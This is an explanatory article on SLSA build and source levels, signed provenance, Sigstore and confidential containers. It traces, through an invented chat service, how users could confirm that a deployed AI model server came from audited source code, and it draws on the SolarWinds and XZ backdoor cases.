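# SLSA supply-chain levels and confidential containers: checking that deployed AI software was built from its reviewed source code

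## From reviewed source code to running software

Programmers write software as source code, which people can read, and build tools turn that code into the files a computer runs. Review happens almost entirely on the source code. *Attestable builds* (Hugenroth, Lins and colleagues, 2025) points out that code reviewers look at changes to the source, and that audit reports cite a commit (a recorded snapshot of a project's source files) instead of the file the company ships. But users depend on the built program, which for a chatbot runs on a machine in a distant data centre. The operator may have published excellent source code, but nothing in a user's conversation with the chatbot shows that the program was built from it.

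SLSA and confidential containers address different parts of this gap. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is an industry specification that sets levels of evidence about how people wrote and built software. Confidential containers use processor features to produce signed evidence of what software started on a remote machine.

### The route from commit to process

Suppose a company runs a chat service and publishes the code of its model server, a program such as vLLM that loads a model's weights (the numbers that training produced) and answers requests. The published code does not save users' conversations, and an outside auditor who read one particular commit agrees.

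That commit sits in a repository on a hosting service such as GitHub. Anyone with write access can add to the repository, and so can the hosting service or anyone who breaks into the service. In one of SLSA's examples, a contractor with repository access at SushiSwap, a cryptocurrency project, pushed a commit that redirected funds to the contractor. In another, attackers broke into the server that held the PHP programming language's source code and inserted two malicious commits.

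Next, a build platform, the service that turns source code into artifacts (files for distribution), fetches the commit, downloads the libraries it depends on and runs the project's build instructions. The platform's operator can interfere at this stage, and so can the cloud provider whose machines the platform rents. Each library has also been through its own development and build process, with its own maintainers and build machines. This matters for AI software because most of it relies on Python packages. *No Snake Oil* (Dietrich and White, 2026) notes that building a Python package may execute arbitrary code, and cites an attack on ultralytics, a widely used computer-vision package, in which attackers hijacked the automated build workflow to insert a cryptocurrency miner.

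The build packs the server into a container image, which bundles a program with the libraries, files and settings it needs, so that it runs the same way on any machine. The platform uploads the image to a registry, from which other machines download it. The registry's operator, or anyone who holds upload credentials, could tamper with the image at this point. In the attack on Codecov, a code-testing service, the intruder used leaked credentials to place a malicious file in the storage bucket from which customers downloaded, without touching the source or the build.

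Finally, a host machine fetches the image and starts it as a container, a group of processes that the host's operating system keeps separate from its other work. This separation protects the host and its other tenants from the container, but it doesn't protect the container from the host. An administrator of the machine can start a different image, change the settings, or copy users' prompts out of the running server's memory without changing any files.

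### Two attacks between the source and the binary

SolarWinds makes Orion, software that organisations use to monitor their computer networks. *Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents* (2022), a report by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, dates the first intrusion into the company's own network to around January 2019. The US government later identified the intruders as Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service. In February 2020, they began adding malicious code to Orion on the build server.

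CrowdStrike's *SUNSPOT*, an analysis by one of the security firms that investigated, describes the tool the attackers left there. Every second, the tool checked whether Microsoft's build program was running. If that program was compiling Orion, the tool replaced one source file, InventoryManager.cs, with a version that contained a backdoor, then restored the original when the build finished. A failed build would have led developers to investigate, so the tool checked that it was replacing the expected version of the file, and the attackers' code turned off compiler warnings that it might have triggered.

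The company's repository never changed, so a reviewer could have read all of it and found nothing wrong. Hugenroth and colleagues note that only forensic work on the build machines exposed the substitution. By then SolarWinds had been offering the compromised updates to customers for months. According to GAO, the company estimated that nearly 18,000 customers could have received one of these updates and that the attackers later exploited fewer than 100 of them. A National Security Council official counted nine federal agencies among the victims.

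XZ Utils is a small compression package whose library, liblzma, is part of many Linux programs. In March 2024 Andres Freund, a software developer, noticed that remote logins on a development version of Debian Linux were using too much processor time. A failed login that normally took 0.3 seconds took 0.8. The cause was a backdoor in liblzma that intercepted part of the login check. Freund disclosed the backdoor on 29 March in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (2024).

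Most of that backdoor was in the public repository, disguised as compressed test files. Changing the C code directly would have been obvious, as *Build Code is Still Code* (2026) observes, and developers do not expect the compile step to read test data. The files were inert in the repository. An extra line in a build script activated them, and Freund found that line only in the release tarballs, the archives that a maintainer packs and publishes for Linux distributions to build from. When a distribution built its package, the line unpacked a hidden script from the test files. The script checked that it was running on the right kind of machine and inside a Debian or RPM package build, then altered the build to add the backdoor to the library.

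Nobody found it odd that the tarballs differed from the repository. Hugenroth and colleagues explain that, in projects with this type of build system, maintainers commonly generate some build files by hand and add them to the archive. In SLSA's terms, an archive of source code is a package, because somebody made it from something else, and only the commit counts as source.

### Digests, signatures and certificates

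A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, called the file's digest. Changing one byte of the file changes the digest. Nobody has published a practical way to make two files with the same digest under SHA-256, the most commonly used hash function, so a digest can identify a file's exact contents. Git, the version-control system, identifies commits by digest, and registries identify container images the same way. An image usually also has a readable tag, such as "latest", but the image's owner can move the tag to another image at any time.

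In the chat company's case, suppose the commit that the auditor read has the digest 4be1, the container image has a97c, and the model weights file has d302. These digests are invented and much shorter than real SHA-256 digests, which have 64 hexadecimal digits, but they are enough to trace one piece of software from reviewed source code to running software.

A digital signature ties a file to a key. The signer uses a private key to compute a value from the file's digest, and anyone with the matching public key can check that value. To learn whose key it is, the checker needs a certificate, which is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a named person or company. The certificate's issuer has a certificate from another issuer, and so on, forming a certificate chain up to a root that the checker's computer already trusts.

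The backdoored Orion file had a valid signature from SolarWinds, dated 24 March 2020, and the company posted the update on its official site, according to FireEye's *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims* (2020). According to Microsoft's *analyzing solorigate*, the signature suggested that the malicious code was added before the final stages of the build. The XZ tarballs also had genuine signatures. The project's longtime maintainer, Larhzu, writes in *xz backdoor* that a second maintainer, using the name Jia Tan, created and signed them.

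Customers who checked these signatures correctly learned that the files came from SolarWinds and from Jia Tan. SLSA's *Software attestations* explains that a bare signature on a file carries only one bit of information. The signer and checker have to agree beforehand what that bit means, such as "we made this" or "this passed our tests". A signer can convey more by signing an explicit statement about the file, for instance that image a97c was built from commit 4be1, with these build instructions, on this platform. A record of this kind is called provenance.

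### Trusted execution environments

Even good provenance only describes files, so it cannot stop an administrator from reading prompts out of memory. That protection has to come from the hardware.

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an area of a computer that the processor isolates so that the machine's operator cannot read or change its memory through software. The user still has to trust the processor, its firmware and the code inside the TEE, but no longer has to trust the host's operating system or the hypervisor, the software that runs several virtual machines on one physical computer. The hypervisor can still pause or stop the protected code.

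Early designs such as Intel SGX protected a single process, and developers had to rewrite parts of their programs to use them. Newer ones, such as Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, protect a whole virtual machine, and existing programs can run in it with few or no changes. A virtual machine that runs inside a TEE is called a confidential virtual machine (CVM). A confidential container runs in a CVM that the host starts for one pod, which is a group of containers that run together. The chat company can therefore run image a97c much as before, and its users no longer have to trust the host's administrator.

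Isolation alone doesn't let a remote user check what is running. The company could falsely claim to use a TEE, or it could put the wrong program in one. So the hardware also takes a measurement, a digest of the code or configuration it loaded, and signs a report that contains it. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, is the standard description of what happens next. The signed report serves as evidence. A verifier compares its measurements with reference values, which are the measurements the right software should produce, and passes the result to whoever has to decide whether to trust the machine. One use listed in the document is a manufacturer releasing the key to an encrypted machine-learning model only after such a check.

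### Two meanings of "attestation"

In SLSA, an "attestation" is a signed statement about software. Processor makers use the same word for the exchange that checks a TEE. The two have little in common beyond a signature, and SLSA's definition includes a note that a software attestation is "not to be confused with a remote attestation in the trusted computing world". They are even easier to confuse when both appear in one system, as happens when a build runs inside a TEE.

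From here on, "provenance" means the record of which source, build instructions and platform produced an artifact. In "hardware attestation", a processor signs a report about the software started on it, and a remote party checks that report. "Evidence" means the signed report.

### Three questions

A user who wants to connect the running chat service with the auditor's opinion of its code needs answers to three questions.

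| Question | For the chat company | What can answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Did anyone review this source? | Did the reviewers approve commit 4be1? | The audit report; review records under SLSA's source track |
| Did this artifact come from that source? | Did a build of 4be1 produce image a97c? | Provenance under SLSA's build track; a reproducible build; a build inside a TEE |
| Is this artifact what is running? | Is the server that answers users running a97c, with weights d302? | Hardware attestation of a confidential container |

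SLSA addresses code review through its source requirements, which version 1.0 of the specification dropped and version 1.2 restored as a separate track. SLSA (2025) announced version 1.2 in November of that year. Even a complete record of review shows only that the review took place. Most of the XZ backdoor was publicly visible in the repository, but no one who looked at it there noticed it.

Provenance could have exposed the XZ attack more easily than the SolarWinds attack. Accurate provenance for the XZ tarballs could not have described a clean build of the public commit, so a distribution that required such a build would have rejected them. The SolarWinds malware changed the source file after the build server had fetched it, so a naive record written by that server would have listed the correct commit and carried a valid signature. Provenance is only as reliable as the platform that generates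 it, and SLSA's levels differ largely in how hard they make it to tamper with a build or forge its record.

An alternative is to rebuild the commit elsewhere and compare the two artifacts. This works if the build is reproducible, meaning that the same inputs always produce a bit-for-bit identical artifact. Many builds are not reproducible. When Dietrich and White rebuilt popular Python packages with two different tools, only 15.4% and 19.1% of the rebuilt files were identical to the published ones.

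Hardware attestation deals with the third question but depends on an answer to the second. The evidence contains a measurement, which is just a digest. The central point of *They don't care about this* (Wilde, Gutfleisch and colleagues, 2026) is that unless someone can trace the measurement back to source code, a user learns that the TEE is running some exact program without learning what the program does. Even perfect provenance for a97c is no help if the host is running something else. So the image digest in the provenance and the one the verifier derives from the evidence must both be a97c.

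The weights fit this scheme less well than the server does. Building commit 4be1 doesn't produce them, and nobody can review them by reading, so a user can only hope to establish that the server loaded file d302 and no other.

Few users will do any of this themselves. Wilde and colleagues suggest that a small number of skilled people could audit the code, rebuild it and publish the reference values, and that everyone else's software could then check the evidence against those values.

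## The SLSA levels and what each one requires

SLSA groups its requirements into tracks, each covering one part of the route from source code to artifact. Within a track, higher levels require stronger evidence. The current version, 1.2, has two tracks. The Build track runs from L0 to L3 and covers how a build turned its inputs into an artifact. The Source track runs from L1 to L4 and covers how a commit got into its repository. A project can be at different levels on the two tracks, so its Source level can't be inferred from "Build L3".

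### From one ladder to two tracks

The first draft, version 0.1, appeared in June 2021 and had a single scale from SLSA 1 to SLSA 4. The levels in SLSA's *Requirements* combined demands on the source, the build and the provenance. SLSA 2 called for version control and a hosted build service. SLSA 3 added isolated builds and a source history with verified identities, which the project had to keep for at least 18 months. SLSA 4 required two people to agree to every change and the build to be hermetic, meaning that it ran without network access and used only inputs declared in advance. A project with one maintainer could never reach SLSA 4, however good its build process, because it had nobody to do the second review.

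Version 1.0, which SLSA (2023) announced in April 2023 as the first stable release, replaced the single ladder of levels with tracks. According to SLSA's *Security levels*, tracks allow progress in one area to be recognised without waiting for progress in an unrelated one. But version 1.0 contained only the Build track. Version 1.1, which SLSA (2025) announced in April 2025, mostly clarified the text, and the source requirements returned only in version 1.2. Version 1.0 also dropped hermetic builds, which the specification still mentions only as a candidate for a future Build L4. SLSA's *Current activities* describes two more tracks, both still drafts, one for the machines that run builds and one for dependencies.

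Because of these changes, the same level number can carry different requirements. SUSE's *SLSA* describes how the Linux company's build service meets SLSA 4, including two-person review, but today's Build track has no fourth level. In 2022, SLSA 3 required a verified source history, which Build L3 does not require today.

### The attacker in SLSA's threat model

SLSA models a build platform as a service with many customers, or tenants. A tenant starts a build by supplying external parameters, such as the address of a repository and the name of a workflow file. The platform's control plane, which its administrators run, reads these parameters, prepares a build environment such as a virtual machine, and starts the tenant's build steps inside it. Those steps can do anything the tenant likes, including downloading more software. At L2 and above, the control plane also produces the provenance.

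The attacker wants to add unofficial behaviour to an artifact without anyone noticing. Suppose a build with parameters P produces an artifact with digest X, and a build with parameters P′ produces one with digest Y. The attacker wants provenance that attributes Y to P. In the chat company's case, P specifies commit 4be1 and the company's release workflow, and X is a97c. Y is e05b, the (again invented) digest of a modified server that saves users' conversations. The attacker therefore needs a record that links e05b to commit 4be1. They could get this by tampering with a genuine build of 4be1, or by building different code and falsifying the record.

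An attacker's options depend on their access to the build platform. A contributor can start their own builds and run any code in them. A maintainer can also run builds under the project's name and change the project's configuration. A platform administrator can read the platform's signing keys and log in to machines during builds. The Build levels address attacks by contributors and maintainers, but even L3 does not cover a malicious administrator.

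Some attacks involve no forgery at all. An attacker might build from a fork of the repository, from an experimental branch, or with a compiler flag that changes the program's behaviour. The provenance then correctly lists P′, and whoever verifies it has to know what P should have been. SLSA's term for this knowledge is "expectations", and L1 is enough to provide a record to compare with them. The other attacks first meet a defence at different levels:

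| Attack | Lowest Build level with a defence |
|---|---|
| Publish e05b with no provenance | L1, if the verifier insists on provenance |
| Publish e05b with the provenance of a97c | L1, because the digests differ |
| Edit the provenance after the build | L2 |
| Get the platform to sign false provenance | L2 weakly, L3 strongly |
| Alter one build from inside another | L3 |
| Steal the signing key from inside a build | L3 |
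| Plant a file in a shared build cache | L3 |
| Abuse an administrator's access to the platform | None |
| Compromise a library that the build uses | None |
| Commit malicious code to the official repository | None; the Source track covers this |

### Build L0 to L3

L0 has no requirements. If an engineer at the chat company builds the image on a laptop and uploads it, users have only the company's word for what is in it.

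At L1 the producer, here the chat company, must build its releases in a consistent way, so that outsiders know what a correct build should look like, and must distribute provenance with them. The build platform must generate this record automatically, and the record must identify the artifact by digest and describe who built it, by what process and from what main input. The record can be incomplete and unsigned, and the platform can be one engineer's workstation. SLSA's *Build* presents L1 as a protection against mistakes, such as releasing a build of a commit that never reached the public repository. L1 does not stop an attacker, since anyone who can replace the image can write a new record to match.

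For L2, the company must run its builds on a hosted platform, such as GitHub Actions or Google Cloud Build. The platform itself must generate and sign the provenance, and users must check that it is authentic. An intruder with stolen upload credentials, like the one at Codecov, can still upload a different file but cannot produce signed provenance for it.

L2 is much weaker against somebody who can run code inside a build. The platform must have some control against tenants tampering with the provenance, but SLSA sets "no minimum bound on the strength" of that control. Forging the provenance takes a deliberate attack, but that attack may be easy. So L2 mainly deters people with something to lose, such as employees who could be fired.

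Most of the additional requirements at L3 apply to the platform. The company has to pick a platform that qualifies and use it as directed.

### What separates L3 from L2

At L3, the platform must keep its signing key in a secure system where only its own service account can use it, and the environment that runs the build steps must not have access to it. As a counterexample, SLSA describes a platform that signs provenance on the same machine that runs a tenant's steps. A malicious step can take the key and create a validly signed record that links e05b to 4be1.

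The control plane must also list every external parameter and generate or check nearly every field itself. L3 requires no fields beyond those at L2, so records from L2 and L3 platforms can look alike, and a user has to know the platform to determine the level.

The main exception is the artifact's digest, which the build steps may report themselves. Reporting a false digest doesn't help an attacker. If a build of the attacker's own repository falsely reports a97c as its output's digest, the record still names the attacker's repository, so a verifier will reject it. Any build could produce a file with that digest anyway, by downloading the original and copying it.

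The other requirement is isolation between builds, even two builds of the same project. Every build gets a fresh environment, and builds that run at the same time must not be able to affect each other. Without this rule, a malicious build can wait on a shared machine until another build starts and then swap that build's source files, much as the SolarWinds attackers' tool did to Orion. It can also replace make, a program that many projects use to run their builds, so that the next build runs a malicious copy. In both cases, the later build's provenance still lists the correct source.

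Build caches, which store compiled pieces of earlier builds to save time, need the same protection. In one of SLSA's examples, an attacker compiles auth.cc with a flag that makes its login check always succeed. If the cache stores the result under the source file's digest alone, later builds of the unchanged source will reuse that compromised result. At L3, a build's output must be the same whether or not it uses the cache.

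Some platforms let a project's owner log in to a running build to debug it, and an attacker with the owner's account could change files in that build. An L3 platform can offer such access only if it records the interaction as one of the build's external parameters. A verifier would then find an unexpected parameter and reject the artifact.

L3 might not have stopped the SolarWinds attack. Using a fresh machine for every build would have removed a tool installed on the build server. But intruders who controlled the build platform could have added the tool to each fresh machine, and L3 doesn't cover that case. The specification states only that higher Build levels would have made it harder for the attackers to forge provenance and gain persistence.

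L3 also does not restrict the build's own steps, which can download the newest version of a library from the internet or run work on a machine outside the platform. The specification describes L3 as "limited to ensuring that a well-intentioned build runs securely".

### The Source track

The Build track doesn't require anyone to read the code. Its model has no separate concept of source and treats a repository's address as another external parameter. Suppose an engineer at the chat company pushes commit 9c02, which saves users' conversations, straight to the main branch, and the release workflow builds it. The provenance is accurate, meets Build L3, and lists the right repository and workflow. An automatic check of those facts would accept the image, although only the author has seen the new code. A user could catch this by accepting only the audited commit, 4be1, or by also requiring a Source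 level.

SLSA's *Source* divides the work between the organisation that owns the repository and the source control system that hosts it, such as GitHub.

At Source L1, the organisation keeps its code in a version control system that gives each revision a permanent identifier, so auditors and users can be sure they are referring to the same commit. The source control system also issues a signed summary of the level each revision meets. However, anyone with write access can still change the code or rewrite its history.

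Source L2 protects the history so that bad changes can be traced, but it doesn't prevent them. The organisation must set up the system so that a branch can only move to commits that descend from the current one, and release tags cannot move at all. Otherwise an attacker could commit malicious code, publish a release from it, and then overwrite the branch to erase the commit. The system must also record, at the time of each change, who made it and which controls applied. A Git commit can carry any author's name, so the record identifies the account that submitted it.

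At Source L3 the organisation chooses rules for particular branches, such as requiring every change to pass certain tests. The system enforces the rules and includes them in its records. It must enforce each rule continuously from a stated revision, and if anyone switches a rule off, the period of continuous enforcement restarts at a later revision. This is aimed at an administrator who disables a rule, pushes a change and turns the rule back on, although users still have to trust the system to record the gap. L3 does not prescribe the rules, so two repositories at this level can have very different ones, and neither has to require review.

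Only Source L4 requires a second person. Two trusted people must agree to every change on a protected branch, and one of them can be the author. They must approve the final version, so an author can't get a harmless change approved and then edit it. Approval in a fork of the repository doesn't count in the original. In version 1.2, the standard values for stating a level in the signed summary stop at 3, so there is none for L4.

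L4 leaves several gaps that would matter to the chat company's users:

- The organisation makes no claims about revisions from before it adopted the level. Code that one person wrote years ago can remain in 4be1 without a second person ever having read it.
- An organisation can permanently exempt trusted robots. One of the specification's examples is Dependabot, a GitHub tool that proposes newer versions of dependencies. A new library version could therefore reach the main branch without human approval, even though SLSA's own threat analysis recommends two-person review for robots' changes.
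- Two reviewers can collude, or one can approve a change without reading it. SLSA lists both as threats that it does not currently address, along with malicious code that looks harmless.
- One person can control two accounts. Projects are supposed to prevent this, but SLSA also accepts pseudonymous contributors, and a project that knows its maintainers only by username has little means of checking.

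Under L4, Jia Tan would have needed another trusted person to approve the test files that hid most of the XZ backdoor, but that reviewer would have seen only compressed data. Review tools at this level should display changes that are not plain text in a form people can understand, but only as far as possible.

A project can join the two tracks by checking the source before building. *SLSA End-to-End With AMPEL & Friends* (2025), a guest post on SLSA's blog, demonstrates this on Fritoto, a working joke program that records whether a build ran on a Friday. Fritoto's release workflow first checks that the commit has a signed summary for Source L3 or higher, and stops if it doesn't. If the chat company's workflow made the same check, Build L3 provenance naming that workflow would also be evidence about the source.

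### Why levels stop at the artifact

Image a97c contains far more than the company's own code. A model server can depend on hundreds of packages, and the image's level covers none of them. The image could be at Build L3 even if every package it depends on were at L0.

The SLSA specification defends keeping an artifact's level independent of its dependencies' levels as the only way to keep the problem tractable. If L3 required L3 dependencies, the chat company could not reach L3 until its libraries did, and those libraries could not reach it until their own dependencies did, and so on back through the compilers used to build other compilers. Work would have to start at the far end of the chain, with what the specification calls "the least risky component". With independent levels, everyone can start at once and deal with the riskiest parts first. The specification presents this as a lesson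 from rolling out other security controls at Google.

Users can apply SLSA recursively by looking up the provenance of each dependency. But even L3 only requires provenance to list dependencies on a best-effort basis, so the starting list may be incomplete. A bigger obstacle is that most open-source projects don't publish the evidence. SLSA's *Dependency Track*, one of the two drafts, gives this as a reason for creating the track.

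This is a serious weakness for the chat company because malicious build code in a Python package would run alongside the company's own build steps. L3 keeps that code away from the signing key and other builds, but doesn't stop it from changing the server's files before the build finishes. The platform would then sign accurate provenance for an image with a backdoor. L3 also doesn't require the company to pin its dependency versions, so two builds of 4be1 a week apart may contain different libraries.

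The draft Dependency track instead grades how an organisation brings packages in. At its first level, Inventoried, the organisation's system records the identity of every package. At the second, Controlled, packages, including the dependencies of dependencies, arrive by a set path, and the system verifies their identity and signs the record. At the third, Screened, nobody can bypass that path and a malicious package can't tamper with the records. SLSA leaves the choice of scans and banned packages to each organisation, so an organisation could let in a malicious package and still record it accurately.

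### Taking the chat company from L1 to L3

Suppose the company is at L1. An engineer runs a release script on a workstation, and the script writes a file stating that commit 4be1 produced image a97c. The company publishes this file beside the image.

To reach L2, the team has to put its build instructions into a workflow on a hosted platform such as GitHub Actions and stop releasing images from workstations. The platform signs the provenance, and the company distributes it with the image.

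Reaching L3 depends on where the provenance is generated. Attested Delivery's *ADR 0002*, one project's record of making this move on GitHub, explains that the project already signed with temporary credentials, so the build had no stored private key to steal. The project still had to move provenance generation out of the build job and into a separate workflow that the job couldn't influence. *From 0 to SLSA Level 3*, a set of conference slides, similarly recommends leaving the decision to sign to a service that the build can't influence. The chat company may not have to design any of this itself, since SLSA's blog reports that ready-made tools for generating level 3 provenance for container images on GitHub have been available since 2023.

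The team might want to run the build on its own machines, for example because compiling GPU code is slow. GitHub allows this through self-hosted runners, which are machines that the customer supplies and the platform sends jobs to. SLSA applies the L3 requirements to every system that contributes to the provenance. A runner must therefore meet them if it supplies some of the information or holds signing credentials, but not if the platform generates the whole record and only sends it jobs. In the latter case, the company could have L3 provenance for an image that it compiled on a machine its own staff control. A suspicious user should find out where the build steps ran before relying on the level.

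With the whole build on GitHub's machines, the L3 record is good evidence that a build of 4be1 produced a97c. The user still has to trust GitHub's administrators and the image's dependencies. The record doesn't establish that the code is harmless, that the company's servers are running a97c, or that they loaded weights d302.

SLSA assumes that the producer is honest, but for a user of the chat service, the company itself might be the attacker. L3 provenance constrains a dishonest company if its code is public. The company can't quietly add the logging code during the build, so it has to put that code in the repository, where an auditor could find it, or hide it in a dependency. If the code is closed, SLSA offers no solution to a malicious producer.

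### Badges and the assessment of build platforms

Companies advertise their SLSA levels. Chainguard announced in *Proven, not promised* that its container images have reached Build L3. AdaCore, which makes programming tools, says its L3 build system helps it meet the objectives of Executive Order 14028, the 2021 US order on cybersecurity.

One objection to SLSA levels is that people can treat them as a compliance formality. Mike Lieberman raised a version of it on SLSA's own blog in *SLSA Is No Free Lunch* (2022), warning that running a build and generating a signed statement doesn't "magically" protect anyone. Brett Smith, a developer at SAS Institute, values SLSA because it turned the order's vague demands into concrete steps, but he ends his post on the same blog, *Supply Chain Robots, Electric Sheep, and SLSA* (2025), by reminding readers that "compliance doesn't equal security". Build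 L3 is particularly open to this objection because it depends on the platform's internal design, which the provenance doesn't reveal.

Under the SLSA specification, people examine a small number of build platforms closely so that software can then check many artifacts automatically. SLSA's questions for the examination cover how many employees have access that could influence a build, what stops them from abusing it, whether the control plane ever fails to produce provenance for a completed build, and what prevents a malicious build from affecting later ones. A platform's operator can answer these questions itself, in which case it should publish its evidence, or it can seek certification from an outside auditor. Assessments should recur regularly.

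The verifier of an artifact keeps a list of platforms and the highest level they trust each one to provide. The specification's sample list includes a platform that is claimed to meet L3 but that the verifier accepts only up to L2. Any platform missing from the list counts as L1, whatever level is claimed for it.

This is a reasonable answer for a buyer with the time and leverage to ask questions, but it helps an ordinary user of the chat service less. The questions have no pass marks, operators may assess themselves, and evidence given to an auditor can stay private. The choice of build platform also matters more than the level number. If the chat company ran its own platform, its employees would be the administrators, and L3 does not guard against administrators. On GitHub, the administrators would work for a company with less reason to falsify the record.

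## How build provenance is written, signed and checked

A user who downloads image a97c with Build L3 provenance must still check whether the provenance describes the build they wanted. SLSA recommends, but doesn't require, a particular file format for provenance. In this format, a predicate describes the build, a statement ties the predicate to particular files, and an envelope carries the statement and its signature.

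Here is a shortened statement for the chat company's image. A real statement uses web addresses to identify types and platforms, and its digests are full length.

```json
{
  "_type": "in-toto statement v1",
  "subject": [{
    "name": "chat-server",
    "digest": {"sha256": "a97c"}
  }],
  "predicateType": "SLSA provenance v1",
  "predicate": {
    "buildDefinition": {
      "buildType": "GitHub Actions workflow v1",
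      "externalParameters": {
        "repository": "chatco/server",
        "ref": "refs/tags/v2.0",
        "workflow": "release.yml"
      },
      "resolvedDependencies": [{
        "uri": "chatco/server@refs/tags/v2.0",
        "digest": {"gitCommit": "4be1"}
      }]
    },
    "runDetails": {
      "builder": {"id": "GitHub-hosted runner"},
      "metadata": {"invocationId": "run 1187"}
    }
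  }
}
```

### The statement

The statement format comes from in-toto, an open-source project for recording the steps of a software supply chain. A statement's `subject` field lists the artifacts it describes, each with a digest and, optionally, a name. in-toto's *Statement layer specification* matches artifacts purely by digest, so the record still applies if somebody renames the image or copies it to another registry. An entry can hold digests from several hash functions, and a match on any one of them is enough, so a verifier has to refuse weak hash functions. Otherwise, an attacker might find a different file that matches under one of them.

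The `predicateType` field is there because in-toto statements can carry other information too, such as the results of a vulnerability scan.

### The build definition and run details

The `buildType` field identifies a build template that explains how to interpret the other fields. Under the GitHub workflow type, for example, `ref` is the Git branch or tag that the platform built.

`externalParameters` holds everything that a tenant of the build platform can set. SLSA treats these values as untrusted, so the verifier has to check them. SLSA also advises platforms to keep them few. If the chat company passed its compiler flags as a parameter, every user would need to know which flags are safe, whereas checking the source also covers flags kept in a repository file. The platform's own settings go in `internalParameters`, which the example omits. They can help with debugging, but nobody needs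 to verify them, because a user who accepts the record already trusts the platform.

`resolvedDependencies` lists what the build fetched. The company could later move the tag v2.0 to another commit, so the platform records the commit that the tag pointed to during the build, 4be1. SLSA's standard checks cover the repository and the external parameters, but checking this field is optional. A user who relies on the audit must also check that the recorded commit is 4be1, the only commit the audit covers.

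Even an honest platform can record the wrong commit. For *Reproducibility is Not Enough*, Solarin, Kalu and colleagues (2026) rebuilt packages from four registries and investigated why some rebuilds differed from the published files. Some release workflows edit the source (to update a version number, for example), commit the change and then publish the package. The provenance lists the commit that triggered the workflow, although the package was built from the later one. Among 134 artifacts analysed in detail, the researchers found 11 mismatches between the commit they had rebuilt and the one that produced the artifact. If the chat company released software this way, the provenance could list 4be1 for an image built from the next commit. The difference would probably be harmless, but a user couldn't tell that from the provenance.

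In `runDetails`, `builder.id` identifies the build platform, including all the hardware, software and people that a user has to trust to run the build and record it faithfully. This field alone is meant to determine the SLSA Build level, so a platform with modes that differ in security must give each mode its own identifier. For example, GitHub's own machines might share one identifier, while each self-hosted runner has a different one. The `metadata` field can hold start and finish times and a run number, which helps an investigator find the logs.

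### The envelope

To sign the statement, the platform encodes it as a block of text, called the payload, and adds a label that gives its type. Google Cloud's *Grafeas v1 API* documentation gives this label as application/vnd.in-toto+json. The in-toto format requires the signature to cover both the label and the payload, so an attacker can't pass off the signed text as another type of document. The payload and label are stored in an envelope, which can carry several signatures. The envelope doesn't contain the image, so the company can store the two separately.

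### Signing with a temporary key

The traditional way to sign software is to create one key pair, publish the public key and guard the private key for years. A thief who copies the private key can sign files until somebody notices and revokes the key. Users also need a reliable way to learn which public key belongs to the project. PyPI (2024), the main registry for Python packages, reviewed the signatures that maintainers had made with long-lived keys and uploaded over the years, and found many that neither its staff nor users could verify.

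Sigstore, an open-source project that runs public signing services, ties signatures to identities instead of long-lived keys. If the chat company's release workflow runs on GitHub Actions, GitHub issues it an identity token, a short signed message that identifies the repository, the workflow file and the branch or tag. The token follows OpenID Connect, a standard many websites also use to let people log in with an account from another site.

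Next, in the process Sigstore describes, a signing program creates a new key pair and sends the public key, with the token, to a certificate authority named Fulcio. Fulcio checks the token and issues a short-lived certificate that binds the key to the workflow's identity. The program signs the provenance and discards the private key. It then enters the digest, signature and certificate in Rekor, a transparency log (a public, append-only record in which outsiders can detect later changes to entries).

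Users may check the signature years after the certificate has expired, so they need to know whether the certificate was valid at the moment of signing. The log entry gives the time of signing. Harness, which makes tools for releasing software, documents this check and two others, which confirm that the certificate chain leads to a trusted root and that the signature matches the certificate's key.

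The chat company now has no long-lived signing key for an intruder to copy. To forge a record in the company's name, an attacker would need a token for its workflow, which they might get by running code inside that workflow. But users have to trust more organisations than if the company kept its own key. According to Sigstore's *Security model*, Fulcio accepts a valid token from a trusted provider as sufficient proof of identity, so an attacker who compromised GitHub's token service could obtain certificates for any project there. Fulcio publishes its certificates in its own log, where the company could spot one it never requested. Rekor's operator could also falsify times over a short period. Somebody has to monitor both logs for these safeguards to work.

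### Trusted publishing

Registries use the same identity tokens to decide who may upload a package, an arrangement called trusted publishing. A maintainer registers a particular workflow with the registry. When the workflow runs, it presents its token, and the registry accepts the upload without a password or stored access key. *Attestations* (2024), by Trail of Bits, the security firm that helped PyPI design the system, says trusted publishing spread rapidly because it is easier to use. GitHub, which owns the JavaScript registry npm, says removing long-lived credentials from build systems is the "number one thing" projects can do to disrupt recent supply-chain attacks.

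Trusted publishing controls the upload, and a registry can offer it without signed provenance. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) reports that the Rust registry crates.io records the repository, run and commit behind a trusted upload but has no signed statement about the build. npm offers provenance, and PyPI has a "publish attestation", a signed record that links a file to the workflow that published it. Sigstore reports that Python projects produce these records by default if they use trusted publishing and the standard GitHub upload tool.

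A workflow that can publish without human approval is also a target for attackers. In May 2026, npm added an optional staging step that holds a new version until a maintainer approves it with a second authentication factor.

### The verification procedure

The verifier's list of trusted platforms must also include who may sign provenance for each one. For example, GitHub can sign for GitHub Actions but not for Google Cloud Build.

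SLSA's procedure then works as follows for the chat company's image:

1. Verify the signature on the envelope. With Sigstore, this includes the certificate chain and the time of signing.
2. Compute the digest of the downloaded image and look for it in the statement's `subject`.
3. Check that the predicate type is SLSA provenance, version 1.
4. Look up the signer and `builder.id` in the list to find the Build level.
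5. Compare the source repository, build type and external parameters with the expected values, and reject any unrecognised parameter.
6. Optionally, check the provenance of the dependencies in the same way.

For image a97c, the expected repository is chatco/server and the expected workflow is release.yml. A verifier can accept a range of values, such as any release tag, if every value in the range is safe. A user who relies on the audit would also require commit 4be1.

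### A correctly signed build of the wrong repository

Suppose an attacker copies the chat company's public code into another repository, mallory/server, adds code that saves users' conversations, and builds it on GitHub. The build produces image e05b, with genuine L3 provenance. The attacker then gets users to download e05b instead of a97c.

| Check | Company's image | Attacker's image |
|---|---|---|
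| Signature | Valid | Valid |
| Digest in `subject` | a97c, matches | e05b, matches |
| Builder | GitHub, L3 | GitHub, L3 |
| Repository | chatco/server, as expected | mallory/server, not expected |

Only comparing the provenance with expectations exposes the attacker's image. A program that stops after checking the builder would report correctly signed Build L3 provenance for both images.

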